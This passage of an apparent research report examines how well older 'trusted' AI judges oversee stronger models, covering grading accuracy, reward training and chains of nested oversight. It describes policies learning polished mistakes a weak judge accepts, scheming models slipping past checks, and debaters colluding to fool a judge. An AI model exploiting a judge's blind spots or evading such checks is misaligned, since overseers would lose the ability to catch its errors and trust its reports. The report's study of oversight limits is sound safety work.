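Leniency also can't explain errors in pairwise comparison, because the judge has to pick one of the two answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on pairs of answers from older, weaker models and tested them on pairs from newer, stronger ones. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. On olympiad-style mathematics, the older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Every judge did worse on the newer models'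 answers.

This drop might partly reflect harder problems, because a strong model tends to produce both right and wrong answers only on problems that are fairly hard for it. But Singh and colleagues also trained the same base models on the newer answers, and the resulting judges, which started with no more ability than the others, scored up to 7.6 percentage points higher on the same test.

A trusted judge could become outdated in the same way, because it can't have learned from models released after its training. The effect may be smaller for a general-purpose model than for these judges, which were trained specifically to grade. Retraining would help, but overseers would then have to repeat some of the verification.

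### What a more capable judge adds

Across all problems, Zhou and colleagues found that judges that solved problems better also graded them better, and the relationship was nearly linear. The relationship looked different when they separated the problems by difficulty.

Balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability on problems of medium difficulty (scores of 0.4 to 0.5). On hard mathematics problems (0.1 to 0.3), it rose at first and then levelled off near 0.65. On hard knowledge and language problems, it barely rose. In one band of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but they graded the problems almost equally well.

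Zhou and colleagues think the best judges still weren't good enough at these problems for their extra ability to help. If so, the plateau is probably not permanent. Current models are far more capable than any of these 15, and a judge that could solve nearly all the hard problems might grade much more accurately. The shape of the curve may carry over to newer models and harder problems, but the value of 0.65 probably won't.

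The easiest problems come close to isolating the second effect. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all of them, but their balanced accuracy as judges still differed by about 0.1. The difference must come from something other than the ability to solve the problems, and Zhou and colleagues suggest it is the ability to spot subtle mistakes in somebody else's reasoning.

More capable judges can be worse at catching some kinds of mistake. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on pairs of answers in which one answer contained a planted flaw. On a difficult subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time overall, compared with 80.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When the flaw was a missing qualification, Sonnet scored only 59.2%, about 11 percentage points below Haiku. The subset included only pairs that at least one judge had got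 wrong, which could distort such comparisons. But in a separate set of 139 pairs chosen without looking at the judges' errors, the two judges best at noticing omissions were among the three worst overall.

Li and colleagues also had a second model write the flawed answers. The judges' scores changed, but for most kinds of flaw their ranking stayed much the same. So a developer could probably use an old policy's answers to tell which of two judges is better, but not how accurate either will be on a new policy.

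### How the accuracy cost can shrink while grading gets worse

Zhou and colleagues tested a strong judge, GPT-4o, and a weak one, Qwen2.5-7B, by having each filter a policy's answers. They measured how much discarding the answers each judge rejected raised the share of correct ones. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the policy got stronger, because both judges missed most of the policy's mistakes. With a strong policy, filtering raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points with either judge. GPT-4o's advantage was also small on very easy problems, where there was little left to improve, and on very hard ones, where neither judge helped much.

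In language reasoning, both judges rejected fewer than half of the strongest policy's wrong answers, and the weak judge rejected more of them than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was still slightly more accurate overall because it accepted more of the correct answers.

If Qwen2.5-7B were the trusted judge and GPT-4o the best available one, using the trusted judge would lose less accuracy as the policy improved, but only because GPT-4o's grading got worse.

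This comparison kept GPT-4o as the judge while the policies got stronger, but a real developer's best judge would improve along with its policy. Whether the loss of accuracy shrinks depends on whether the best judge gets better at finding mistakes as fast as the policy's mistakes get harder to find.

A simple model shows what difference this makes. Say that a judge of capability *c* rejects a wrong answer with probability

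TNR = 1/(1 + e^(*s* − *c*)),

where *s* is the subtlety of the policy's mistakes. When *c* equals *s*, the judge catches half of them. The trusted judge is stuck at *c* = 0, perhaps because of a capability ceiling. The frontier is *x* units ahead, and so is the best available judge. Suppose that mistakes get subtler one and a half times as fast as the frontier advances, with *s* = 1.5*x* − 1.5, and that both judges accept every correct answer. The units are arbitrary and aren't index points.

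| Capability gap (*x*) | Balanced accuracy, best judge | Balanced accuracy, trusted judge | Accuracy cost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% | 0 |
| 1 | 87% | 75% | 12 |
| 2 | 81% | 59% | 22 |
| 3 | 75% | 52% | 23 |
| 4 | 69% | 51% | 18 |
| 6 | 59% | 50% | 9 |

The loss grows until the gap reaches about three units, then shrinks. At a gap of six it is smaller than at a gap of one, even though the trusted judge is by then no more accurate than a coin toss.

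The result changes if mistakes get subtler only as fast as the frontier advances (*s* = *x* − 1.5). The best judge then stays at 91% accuracy, and its lead over the trusted judge climbs towards 41 percentage points without ever falling. If mistakes get subtler half as fast, the best judge approaches 100% and its lead approaches 50 points. The trusted judge ends up close to 50% in all three versions, so its own accuracy on the current policy's answers is a much better warning than the best judge's lead.

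*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as solvers and judges. It found that better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The more closely a judge's own solutions resembled the policy's, the more of the policy's errors it accepted.

A developer whose best available judge is the policy itself, or a close relative, may therefore be nearer to the version in the table. In that version, the accuracy lost by using an old trusted judge instead eventually shrinks. If the developer can use another company's frontier model, its best judge is more likely to keep up, and insisting on an old trusted judge will lose more accuracy. The trusted judge may also be lenient towards its own developer's newer models. Lu and colleagues don't show how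 quickly that leniency fades from one generation to the next, because they count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

The gap matters least when checking an answer takes much less skill than finding it. Solving a hard Sudoku can take a long search, but anybody can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. A judge years behind the frontier could do this reliably, however capable the model that filled in the grid.

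Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than with questions about science, social science or everyday knowledge. To check an answer to one of those knowledge questions, a judge needs roughly what it would need to answer the question itself.

But an old judge can fail even in a subject that is relatively easy to check. Mathematics was among the subjects where checking helped most in the study by Lu and colleagues, yet it was also where Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers. Lu and colleagues averaged over policies of many strengths, which would hide a sharp drop in accuracy on the strongest ones. A long mathematical argument is also harder to check than a Sudoku grid, because the judge has to notice a missing case and has no simple rule for where to look.

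According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), a model needs less exposure to a fact to recognise it as true than to state it unprompted. A judge can therefore check some facts that it couldn't have supplied, but with too little exposure it can do neither. Unless it can look things up, it will be in that position for anything that happened after its training. The number of months by which the judge lags behind the frontier model therefore matters directly here, however capable the judge is.

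An answer key makes checking easier still. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten judges the correct answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, and had them grade Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses. The judges ranged from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.5 and averaged 96.5% accuracy. But that average couldn't have been lower than about 90%, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judging set-ups agreed on it, and the set-ups agreed often. Still, so much agreement suggests that a judge given the answer doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. Krumdick and colleagues tested judges with and without reference answers and found that it matters a great deal whether the judge could have answered the question itself.

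### Evidence from newer models

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had stronger models argue for answers in front of weaker models acting as judges. They mainly tested whether debate could help a weak judge, so their results are less useful for measuring how quickly an unaided judge gets worse as the gap widens. The models they used, like those Zhou and colleagues used, are now well out of date.

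A judge that is far enough behind the model it evaluates can do worse than picking at random. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model answers a question and another challenges it over several rounds, and the procedure then selects the answers that should be more reliable. On Humanity's Last Exam, with GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro challenging, the selected answers were right 27.9 percentage points more often than the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenging, they were right 7.1 percentage points less often. Haiku objected to things it partly recognised and accepted whatever it couldn't evaluate.

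The same paper kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the answering model on easier science questions and replaced a weak challenger, Flash-Lite, with GPT-5.5-pro. The approved answers were right 97.3% of the time with either challenger. Among the remaining answers, the share that were right fell from 90.7% with Flash-Lite to 80.0% with GPT-5.5-pro, because the stronger challenger left more of the mistakes in that group. A developer that checked only the approved answers would have seen no difference between the two challengers.

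*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) comes closest to comparing generations of judges. It uses four successive models from the Chinese developer MiniMax, M2 to M2.7, to grade the same sets of answers. On three sets of pairwise comparisons, moving to the next release never changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine changes was statistically significant. By contrast, moving from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion raised accuracy on one set from 46.3% to 61.7%.

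Being one release behind may reduce a judge's accuracy more than these results suggest. Yang and colleagues kept the answers fixed while changing the judges, so they did not measure the effect of a stronger policy's subtler mistakes. MiniMax's releases may also have improved mainly in other areas, since its training for the series focused on models that act as agents.

The policy's effect is also hard to isolate. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined how recognisable wrong answers are as wrong when they pass flawed automatic tests. It compared a small model (1.5 billion parameters) with two models from frontier laboratories, and it explicitly warns against attributing the difference to capability. The sets of answers and the stage of the experiment also differed. Zhou and colleagues' trend is more convincing because they had 15 policies, but those policies also differed in family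 and style.

No published study seems to measure how grading accuracy changes with months of lag within one developer's series of models. Engels and colleagues relate the success of oversight to a difference in capability, so a developer would still have to convert months of lag into a difference in capability. A developer could measure the effect of lag directly and fairly simply by having each of its past flagship models grade the newest one's answers to problems with known solutions. It could then repeat the test with answers from an older model to see whether accuracy changes with lag in the same way.

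The TNR of 17% gives one point on such a curve. It comes from Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba released in September 2024, grading Qwen3-32B, a next-generation model that Alibaba released about seven months later. If this pair were typical, a seven-month lag would be enough to make a judge miss five out of six mistakes in mathematics. But the two models also differ in size, neither was at the overall frontier, and nobody had reset the judge's standards for the new policy.

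## When a weak judge stops being usable

No single accuracy marks the point where a judge stops being usable, because that depends on what the developer does with the verdicts. A judge that rejects only 17% of a policy's wrong answers is useless for some jobs, but for others it might just be slow.

Most of this section uses one example, in which a policy answers 90% of its questions correctly and the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers (an assumed TPR of 0.95). The example uses two TNRs that Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.68 on a weak policy's mistakes and 0.17 on a strong policy's. The policy's accuracy stays at 90% in both cases, so only the TNR changes. The calculations are this report's own except where a source is named.

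### Filtering answers

A developer can keep only the answers that a judge accepts. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 855 of those, a TNR of 0.68 means it also accepts 32 of the 100 wrong ones, so 96.4% of the accepted answers are correct. With a TNR of 0.17, it accepts 83 wrong ones, and the figure drops to 91.2%, barely better than the 90% the developer would get without a judge.

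The results are even worse for the discarded answers. At a TNR of 0.68, the judge discards 113 answers, 68 of which are wrong. At a TNR of 0.17, it discards 62 answers and only 17 are wrong, so nearly three quarters of the answers it discards are correct.

A filter multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/(1 − TNR). The odds here start at 9 to 1. A TNR of 0.68 roughly triples them to 27 to 1, while a TNR of 0.17 only raises them to about 10 to 1. Any judge that accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones helps a little, but developers usually need the accepted answers to meet a particular standard. For 95% of the accepted answers from this policy to be correct, the TNR has to be at least 0.55, and for 99%, about 0.91.

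The threshold also depends on the policy's accuracy. If the questions are harder and the policy answers only half of them correctly, the judge needs a TNR of 0.95 to meet the same 95% standard.

### Estimating a model's error rate

Estimation seems more forgiving than filtering, because the developer only needs to know how many answers are wrong, not which ones. In general form, the earlier correction for known error rates turns *a*, the share of answers that the judge accepts, into an estimate of the share that are right:

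(*a* + TNR − 1)/(TPR + TNR − 1).

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's index, or J. It is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect judge has a J of 1. At a J of zero, the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information, and the formula divides by zero.

In the example, J falls from 0.63 to 0.12. With the higher TNR, the judge would accept 32% of answers from a policy that is always wrong and 95% from one that is always right. With the lower TNR, those rates are 83% and 95%, so a small change in the acceptance rate produces a large change in the estimate. The developer needs about 16 times as many graded answers for the same precision, even if it knows the judge's error rates exactly.

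Machine grading is cheap, so grading 16 times as many answers might be affordable. The bigger problem is not knowing the judge's error rates exactly. Suppose the developer believes the TPR is 0.95 when it is really 0.92. If the TNR is 0.68, the corrected estimate is 86% when the true value is 90%. If the TNR is 0.17, the estimate falls to 67.5%, and grading more answers doesn't reduce the error.

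*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Its confidence intervals include the uncertainty in those rates. In simulations with a TPR of 0.9, a TNR of 0.7 and 200 calibration answers, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals built on the raw acceptance rate almost always missed it. The correction also brought the bias close to zero on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. However, the intervals for six models' win rates were still 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

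If people are labelling answers anyway, the developer could skip the judge and estimate the policy's accuracy from the labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, this was more precise than the corrected estimate for all seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to matching it. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected estimate using GPT-4.1-mini was more precise than the labels-only estimate. In the running example, the corrected estimate has 1.8 times the variance of the labels-only estimate at a TNR of 0.68, and 44 times at 0.17.

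The method, unlike some of its rivals, still works if the policy being tested is more or less accurate than the one used for calibration. But a lagging judge adds another difficulty because, as described earlier, its error rates can change with the policy. Suppose a developer calibrates on a policy whose mistakes the judge catches 68% of the time (a TNR of 0.68), then tests one whose mistakes the judge catches only 17% of the time. The developer would estimate that the new policy is 98% correct when the true figure is 90%. Each new policy therefore needs new human labels, an expense that using a judge was supposed to avoid.

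#### The most a weaker judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels a judge can save at best. They studied methods that combine a few human labels with many judge verdicts. The developer uses the answers that have both to measure how far the judge's average score is from the true average, then subtracts that bias from the judge's average on the remaining answers. With the right weighting, this is at least as precise as using the human labels alone.

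A judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. In the running example, that limit is 36% at a TNR of 0.68 and 2% at 0.17. A developer that would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still needs at least 644 with the first judge and 978 with the second.

The main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the policy is. Such a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half, however many answers it grades. This makes intuitive sense, because if the policy gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and the judge misgrades 13, the judge makes more mistakes than it is trying to count.

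The condition holds at a TNR of 0.17, where the judge is right 87.2% of the time, but not at 0.68, where it is right 92.3% of the time. Even at 0.68, the saving is below half. Judges also have to be more accurate as policies improve. When a policy is right 98% of the time, a judge that grades 97% of its answers correctly is subject to the limit. A more general version of the theorem implies that to cut the labels tenfold, a judge can make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the policy.

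The theorem also explains why the judges in the other study did so poorly. With a random calibration sample and unlimited verdicts, algebra shows that the corrected estimate of Lee and colleagues beats the human labels alone only when ρ² is above one half. So a judge that is no more accurate than the policy cannot meet that condition.

The bound assumes that people label a random sample of answers, that the estimate is right on average, and that the method doesn't model which questions are hard. Comparing the judge's accuracy with the policy's also makes most sense when grading is about as difficult as answering. If grading is much easier, the judge can grade more accurately than a stronger policy answers, and the bound doesn't apply.

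Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on a chatbot benchmark. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judges saved at most half of the labels, and often far fewer, except when flagship models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report a probability helped somewhat, but not enough to break the limit when the evaluated models were strong. The models tested are now old, but the proof of the limit doesn't depend on them.

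A developer can also accept a slightly biased estimate in return for less random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* does this by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when the method also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, but they reduce the number of labels a developer needs by far less than a factor of ten.

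#### Ranking and certifying models

A weak judge can even rank strong models backwards, so a developer using an old judge could mistake a real improvement for a step backwards. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing a model's answers with its own, 80 of which are right. One model gets the same 80 right plus five more, so it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes and scores 95. A better model gets the same 80 right plus 15 more, so it shares only five mistakes and scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if the models get right everything that the judge gets right. When Llama 3 70B judged ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

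Sometimes a developer only has to show that a model's error rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a rejection rate for the judge, then adds a margin for uncertainty about the judge's own errors. Suppose the limit is 15% and the model's true error rate is 10%. A judge that rejects 68% of wrong answers (a TNR of 0.68) would reject 14.5% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit and 11.3% of this model's answers. At a TNR of 0.17, those figures fall to 6.8% and 6.2%, and an error of one percentage point in the developer's estimate of how often the judge rejects correct answers is enough to hide the difference.

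Feng and colleagues find that this uncertainty makes it harder to certify good models. With 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, every practical method they compared was worse at this than a test given the judge's exact error rates.

### Supplying training reward

In reinforcement learning, a judge can be wrong about individual answers and still be useful. If its errors are random, they cancel out over many examples, so correct answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones.

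Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed this in *Rate or Fate?* for a common training method that compares each answer's reward with its group's average. In their equations, the direction of learning depends only on the sign of J. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, training makes the policy worse. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training steps needed, but the policy ends up in the same place. Rad and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to write Python, using randomly corrupted rewards. As predicted, its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on imperfect graders, also scales the training signal by J.

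The size of the slowdown depends on how accurate the policy already is. The speed of learning relative to a perfect judge works out to ρ, the same correlation that limits how many labels a judge can save, so we can compare the three uses directly. The table holds the policy's accuracy at 90% and the TPR at 0.95.

| TNR | Accepted answers that are correct | Human labels saved, at best | Training steps, compared with a perfect judge |
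|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 98.2% | 50% | 1.4 times |
| 0.68 | 96.4% | 36% | 1.7 times |
| 0.55 | 95.0% | 25% | 2 times |
| 0.17 | 91.2% | 2% | 6.7 times |
| 0.05 | 90.0% | 0% | no learning |

At a TNR of 0.17, the judge is nearly useless as a filter and saves almost no labels, but training still works for a developer willing to pay nearly seven times as much. If the judge's errors were random, training would be the last of these three uses to fail.

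The slowdown gets worse as the policy approaches perfection. In the model that Rad and colleagues use, if the judge never rejects a correct answer, the share of wrong answers falls as the inverse square of the number of steps, so halving it takes about 1.4 times as many steps. If the judge sometimes rejects correct answers, halving it takes twice as many. The policy may therefore need far more steps to reach the same result in the end.

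*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the verifier's false positive and false negative rates between 5% and 50%. The best average score on unit tests was 0.892 with both at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%. At 50%, the verdicts are coin flips, so most of the 0.781 can't have come from them. The results cover a single random seed, and some of the training also penalised badly formatted answers, which gave the model another signal. The table also stops at a judge that accepts half of the wrong answers, while a judge with a TNR of 0.17 accepts 83% of them.

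#### Errors that the policy can learn

A weak judge's errors are systematic. It accepts the kinds of mistake it can't detect, and a policy trained on its judgments can learn to make more of those mistakes.

Suppose that 60% of a policy's answers are correct, 38% contain an obvious mistake and 2% contain a polished mistake. The judge accepts 95% of the correct answers, 10% of the obvious mistakes and 99% of the polished ones. Its TNR is 86% and its J is 0.81, which is higher than that of any judge in the table above. In each round of training, every kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

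| Training round | Answers that are correct | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 63% |
| 3 | 96% | 95% |
| 50 | 79% | 96% |
| 100 | 33% | 98% |
| 150 | 6% | 99% |

The policy improves quickly at first because the obvious mistakes disappear. By round 3, nearly all the remaining mistakes are polished ones, and J has dropped just below zero even though the judge hasn't changed. From then on, the policy gets worse while the judge's scores keep going up. A J measured before training reflects the mistakes the policy makes at that point, and Rad and colleagues note that the error rates can drift during training.

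The numbers are invented, and real training may amplify rare answers less. But the rise and fall is a known pattern. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised answers against one reward model and checked them with another, whose scores they treated as the true ones. With enough optimisation, the first model's score kept rising while the second model's score fell.

More recent results are mixed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained models from three families on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow in any family, and it shrank slightly in one. The random-error theory predicts this, since J was positive throughout. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain predictable tasks, and this didn't show in the average. A fixed set of tests can also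 be exploited in fewer ways than a language model, which a confident tone might sway.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running systems that rewrote prompts to raise an AI judge's scores. He reports that these systems exploited scoring errors instead of averaging them out. This is one practitioner's account, and several of his examples involve faulty software around the judge, so it provides little evidence of how often such systems exploit a weak judge's own blind spots.

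The kind of error a judge makes matters as well as the number. Rejecting correct answers at random mostly slows learning, but accepting wrong ones may teach the policy something bad. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), AI judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers tend to reject correct ones. A lagging judge probably leans further towards the more dangerous error, since its TNR falls as the policy improves.

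Training therefore requires J to be positive for every kind of mistake the policy can find, not just on average. That is, the judge must accept each kind of mistake less often than it accepts correct answers. This threshold is much stricter than the one for random errors, and a developer can't check in advance whether a judge meets it, because some of those mistakes won't appear until training has begun.

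### Judges that can decline to grade

A judge may remain usable on some questions long after it has failed on others. One way to use this is to let the judge decline to give a verdict when it is unsure.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested such judges on four sets of factual questions. The judge first grades an answer from memory. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it declines to grade the answer. The developer chooses the highest error rate it will tolerate, and the method uses answers with known grades to set the uncertainty cutoff. The table shows the share of answers that one judge, Qwen3-14B, graded. The answers came from a weaker policy, Qwen3-8B, and a stronger one, Llama 3.1 70B.

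| Question set | Weaker policy, 20% errors allowed | Stronger policy, 20% errors allowed | Weaker policy, 10% errors allowed | Stronger policy, 10% errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 100% | 100% | 78% | 46% |
| PopQA | 100% | 77% | 89% | 4% |
| HotpotQA | 86% | 53% | 26% | 7% |
| Natural Questions | 81% | 51% | 5% | 5% |

With the looser limit, switching to the stronger policy doesn't reduce Qwen3-14B's coverage on TriviaQA, but reduces it by about a third on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. With the stricter limit, the judge still grades nearly half of the stronger policy's TriviaQA answers, but almost none of its other answers. Whether Qwen3-14B is still usable therefore depends on both the dataset and the limit.

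Much of the judge's coverage comes from web search. At the 20% limit, the judge could grade 53% of the stronger policy's HotpotQA answers when it could search, but only 24% from memory.

Coverage doesn't drop for every judge when the policy is stronger. Badshah and colleagues write that it does, but in their results at the 20% limit, the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, grades more of the stronger policy's answers on three of the four sets. A likely reason is that the limit applies to all verdicts together, so when a policy is usually right, a judge can keep its error rate low by accepting nearly every answer.

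This is a weakness of the approach for a lagging judge. In the running example, the judge with a TNR of 0.17 gets 12.8% of its verdicts wrong, so it could grade every answer and stay within a 15% limit while missing five mistakes out of six. To prevent this, a developer would have to set a separate limit on the judge's error rate for wrong answers. The developer would also have to choose the cut-offs again for each new policy, because the guarantee depends on the calibration answers coming from the same source as the answers being graded.

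### How long a judge stays usable

Suppose a judge is good enough for a particular job as long as it trails the policy by no more than G* points on Epoch's index. If the frontier gains *g* points a year, the judge reaches that limit G*/*g* years after its release. Verification takes V, which uses up some of that time before the judge starts work.

If the developer keeps replacing its judge and checks its models in parallel, the average gap is *gV*. The judge is then usable only while *gV* is below *G*, which means each check has to take less time than a judge's useful life. If a single team does the checks and always takes the newest model next, the lag peaks at almost 2*V* when releases are frequent. The condition becomes 2*gV* < *G*, so each check has to take less than half of a judge's useful life.

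The table assumes a G* of 15 points. Growth of 15 points a year is roughly the recent trend, and the other rows double and triple it.

| Growth (points a year) | Useful life from release, and longest V with parallel checks | Useful life left after a six-month check | Longest V with one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 30 | 6 months | none | 3 months |
| 45 | 4 months | none | 2 months |

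At the recent trend, a judge that took six months to verify is then usable for six months, and either way of organising the checks only just works. If growth is twice as fast, the judge reaches its limit on the day it passes verification. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a speed-up of about that size, so a developer with a six-month check could be left without a usable judge even though verification takes no longer than before.

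These conditions are approximate. For the single team, 2V is a slight overestimate. With a release every three months and a six-month check, the lag peaks at nine months, which is about 11 points at the recent trend. With parallel checks, *g*V is an average, and the gap is sometimes larger. At 15 points a year, the developer with an eight-month check and a release every six months has an average gap of 10 points, but the gap at any given time is either 7.5 or 15. If G* were 12, the judge would meet the condition on average but be unusable a third of the time.

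The 15-point figure is an assumption. None of these studies measured G*, and nobody seems to have published a value for it. G* probably varies by task. It may be practically unlimited for checking a finished Sudoku grid and well below 15 points for hard mathematics. And if Lewis is right that index points aren't equal steps, a G* measured at today's frontier might not hold once the frontier is 30 points higher.

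## Ways to keep a trusted judge close enough to be useful

A developer can get more use out of each trusted judge by shortening V, slowing *g*, or raising G*, the capability gap at which the judge stops being good enough.

With growth of 30 points a year, a six-month check (V) and a G* of 15 points, the developer's judge reaches its limit on the day it passes. Any one of three changes would give the developer three months of work from each judge: cutting V by half, to three months; slowing growth by a third, to 20 points a year; or raising G* by half, to 22.5 points.

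### Shorter verification

#### Passing trust from one model to the next

Overseers need a reason other than weakness to trust a model above the capability ceiling. One idea is to have the newest trusted model check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would work.

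They treat each check as a game between an overseer and a model that is trying to get past it. Models play both roles against one another, and their win rates give each model two Elo ratings, one per role. Elo ratings come from chess. If O is the overseer's rating and A is its opponent's, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((A − O)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in eleven.

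Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to general ability, which they measure by a model's Chatbot Arena rating. They propose a curve with three phases. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and its rating is flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line. Once the model has mastered the game, the rating is flat again.

They tested the curve on a game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it. Ratings followed the curve fairly well and levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy of starting with 1 and then always reaching 6, 11 and 16.

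An old judge remains useful for any kind of check it has already mastered, as it might have with finished Sudoku grids. The curve is flat at the top, so a newer judge would be no better at these checks.

Every check in a chain has to succeed, because a scheming model that got through would go on to approve others. The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that a model's rating at the game, in either role, rises one point for every point of general ability, and that an overseer rates 400 points higher than an opponent of equal general ability. The trusted model is 400 points behind the model the developer wants to verify in general ability. If it checks that model directly, its advantage as overseer cancels its disadvantage in ability, and it wins half the time. With one model halfway between them, each check spans 200 points and succeeds 76%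 of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. The last column assumes six weeks per check.

| Steps | Ability gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 50% | 50% | 6 weeks |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 100 points | 85% | 52% | 24 weeks |
| 10 | 40 points | 89% | 31% | 60 weeks |

Two steps work best here. Adding more steps makes each check easier but creates more chances to fail. The checks also have to run one after another, so each adds verification time while frontier models keep improving. The developer also needs a suitable model at each intermediate level, although it could perhaps use a smaller model or an earlier training checkpoint.

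A chain helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight for models of equal ability. Without the 400-point advantage, the trusted model would succeed 9% of the time with one step and 6% of the time with two.

Engels and colleagues measured ratings in four games, including debate. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and each can read everything the other has written. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and decides which answer is right. If the question is about an article, the judge can't see the article. The judge has the role of overseer, and the debaters are its opponents.

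In debates on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. Two other sets gave similar results, and on a fourth, capability made little difference in either role. If stronger debaters don't make judging harder, a judge's accuracy in debate depends on its own ability and not on how far it is behind the debaters. But this assumes the debaters compete honestly, and two advanced models might instead cooperate to fool the judge.

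Engels and colleagues estimate that a chain bridging a 400-point gap with the best number of steps would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate looks much better than it is, because a judge picking a side at random would be right half of the time, while a random player would almost never win the other three games.

These estimates could be too pessimistic for a trusted judge. A 400-point gap is large, since by the Elo formula people would prefer the stronger model's answers ten times in eleven. Overseers also look at many transcripts rather than playing a single game, and one clear case of sabotage might be enough to reject a model. If they have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, they have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 independent attempts. This doesn't help against a model that waits for one good opportunity.

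The estimates could also be too optimistic. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains from those, which assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If every model in the chain has the same blind spot, adding steps won't expose it. The researchers also told the models to be deceptive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might be better or worse at it.

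Even a fairly reliable chain is likely to fail eventually if the developer has to extend it for every generation. Engels and colleagues give a formula for when control is more likely than not to have failed. If each generation's check succeeds 85% of the time, that point comes after little more than four generations, or about seven months at seven weeks per generation. At 99%, it comes after 69 generations, or about nine years. Passing trust along could therefore get a developer past the capability ceiling for a while, but the individual checks have to be very reliable for the chain to last.

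#### Trusting a model only to judge

A developer can also shorten V by verifying only that a model grades honestly. In the rough table of verification times, this check took three weeks, compared with six and a half months for an audit followed by a clean record. Even if the check began on release day, a frontier advancing 30 index points a year would gain less than two points before it finished.

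This makes the most sense if the developer limits what the judge can do. A judge that has no tools, internet access or memory between questions, and outputs only a verdict, can do little harm except by misgrading. The developer can also hide which model wrote each answer and what the grades are for. That would remove the kind of sentence that changed Claude Opus 4.8's labels in Lynch and colleagues' experiments, though a capable judge might still guess the purpose.

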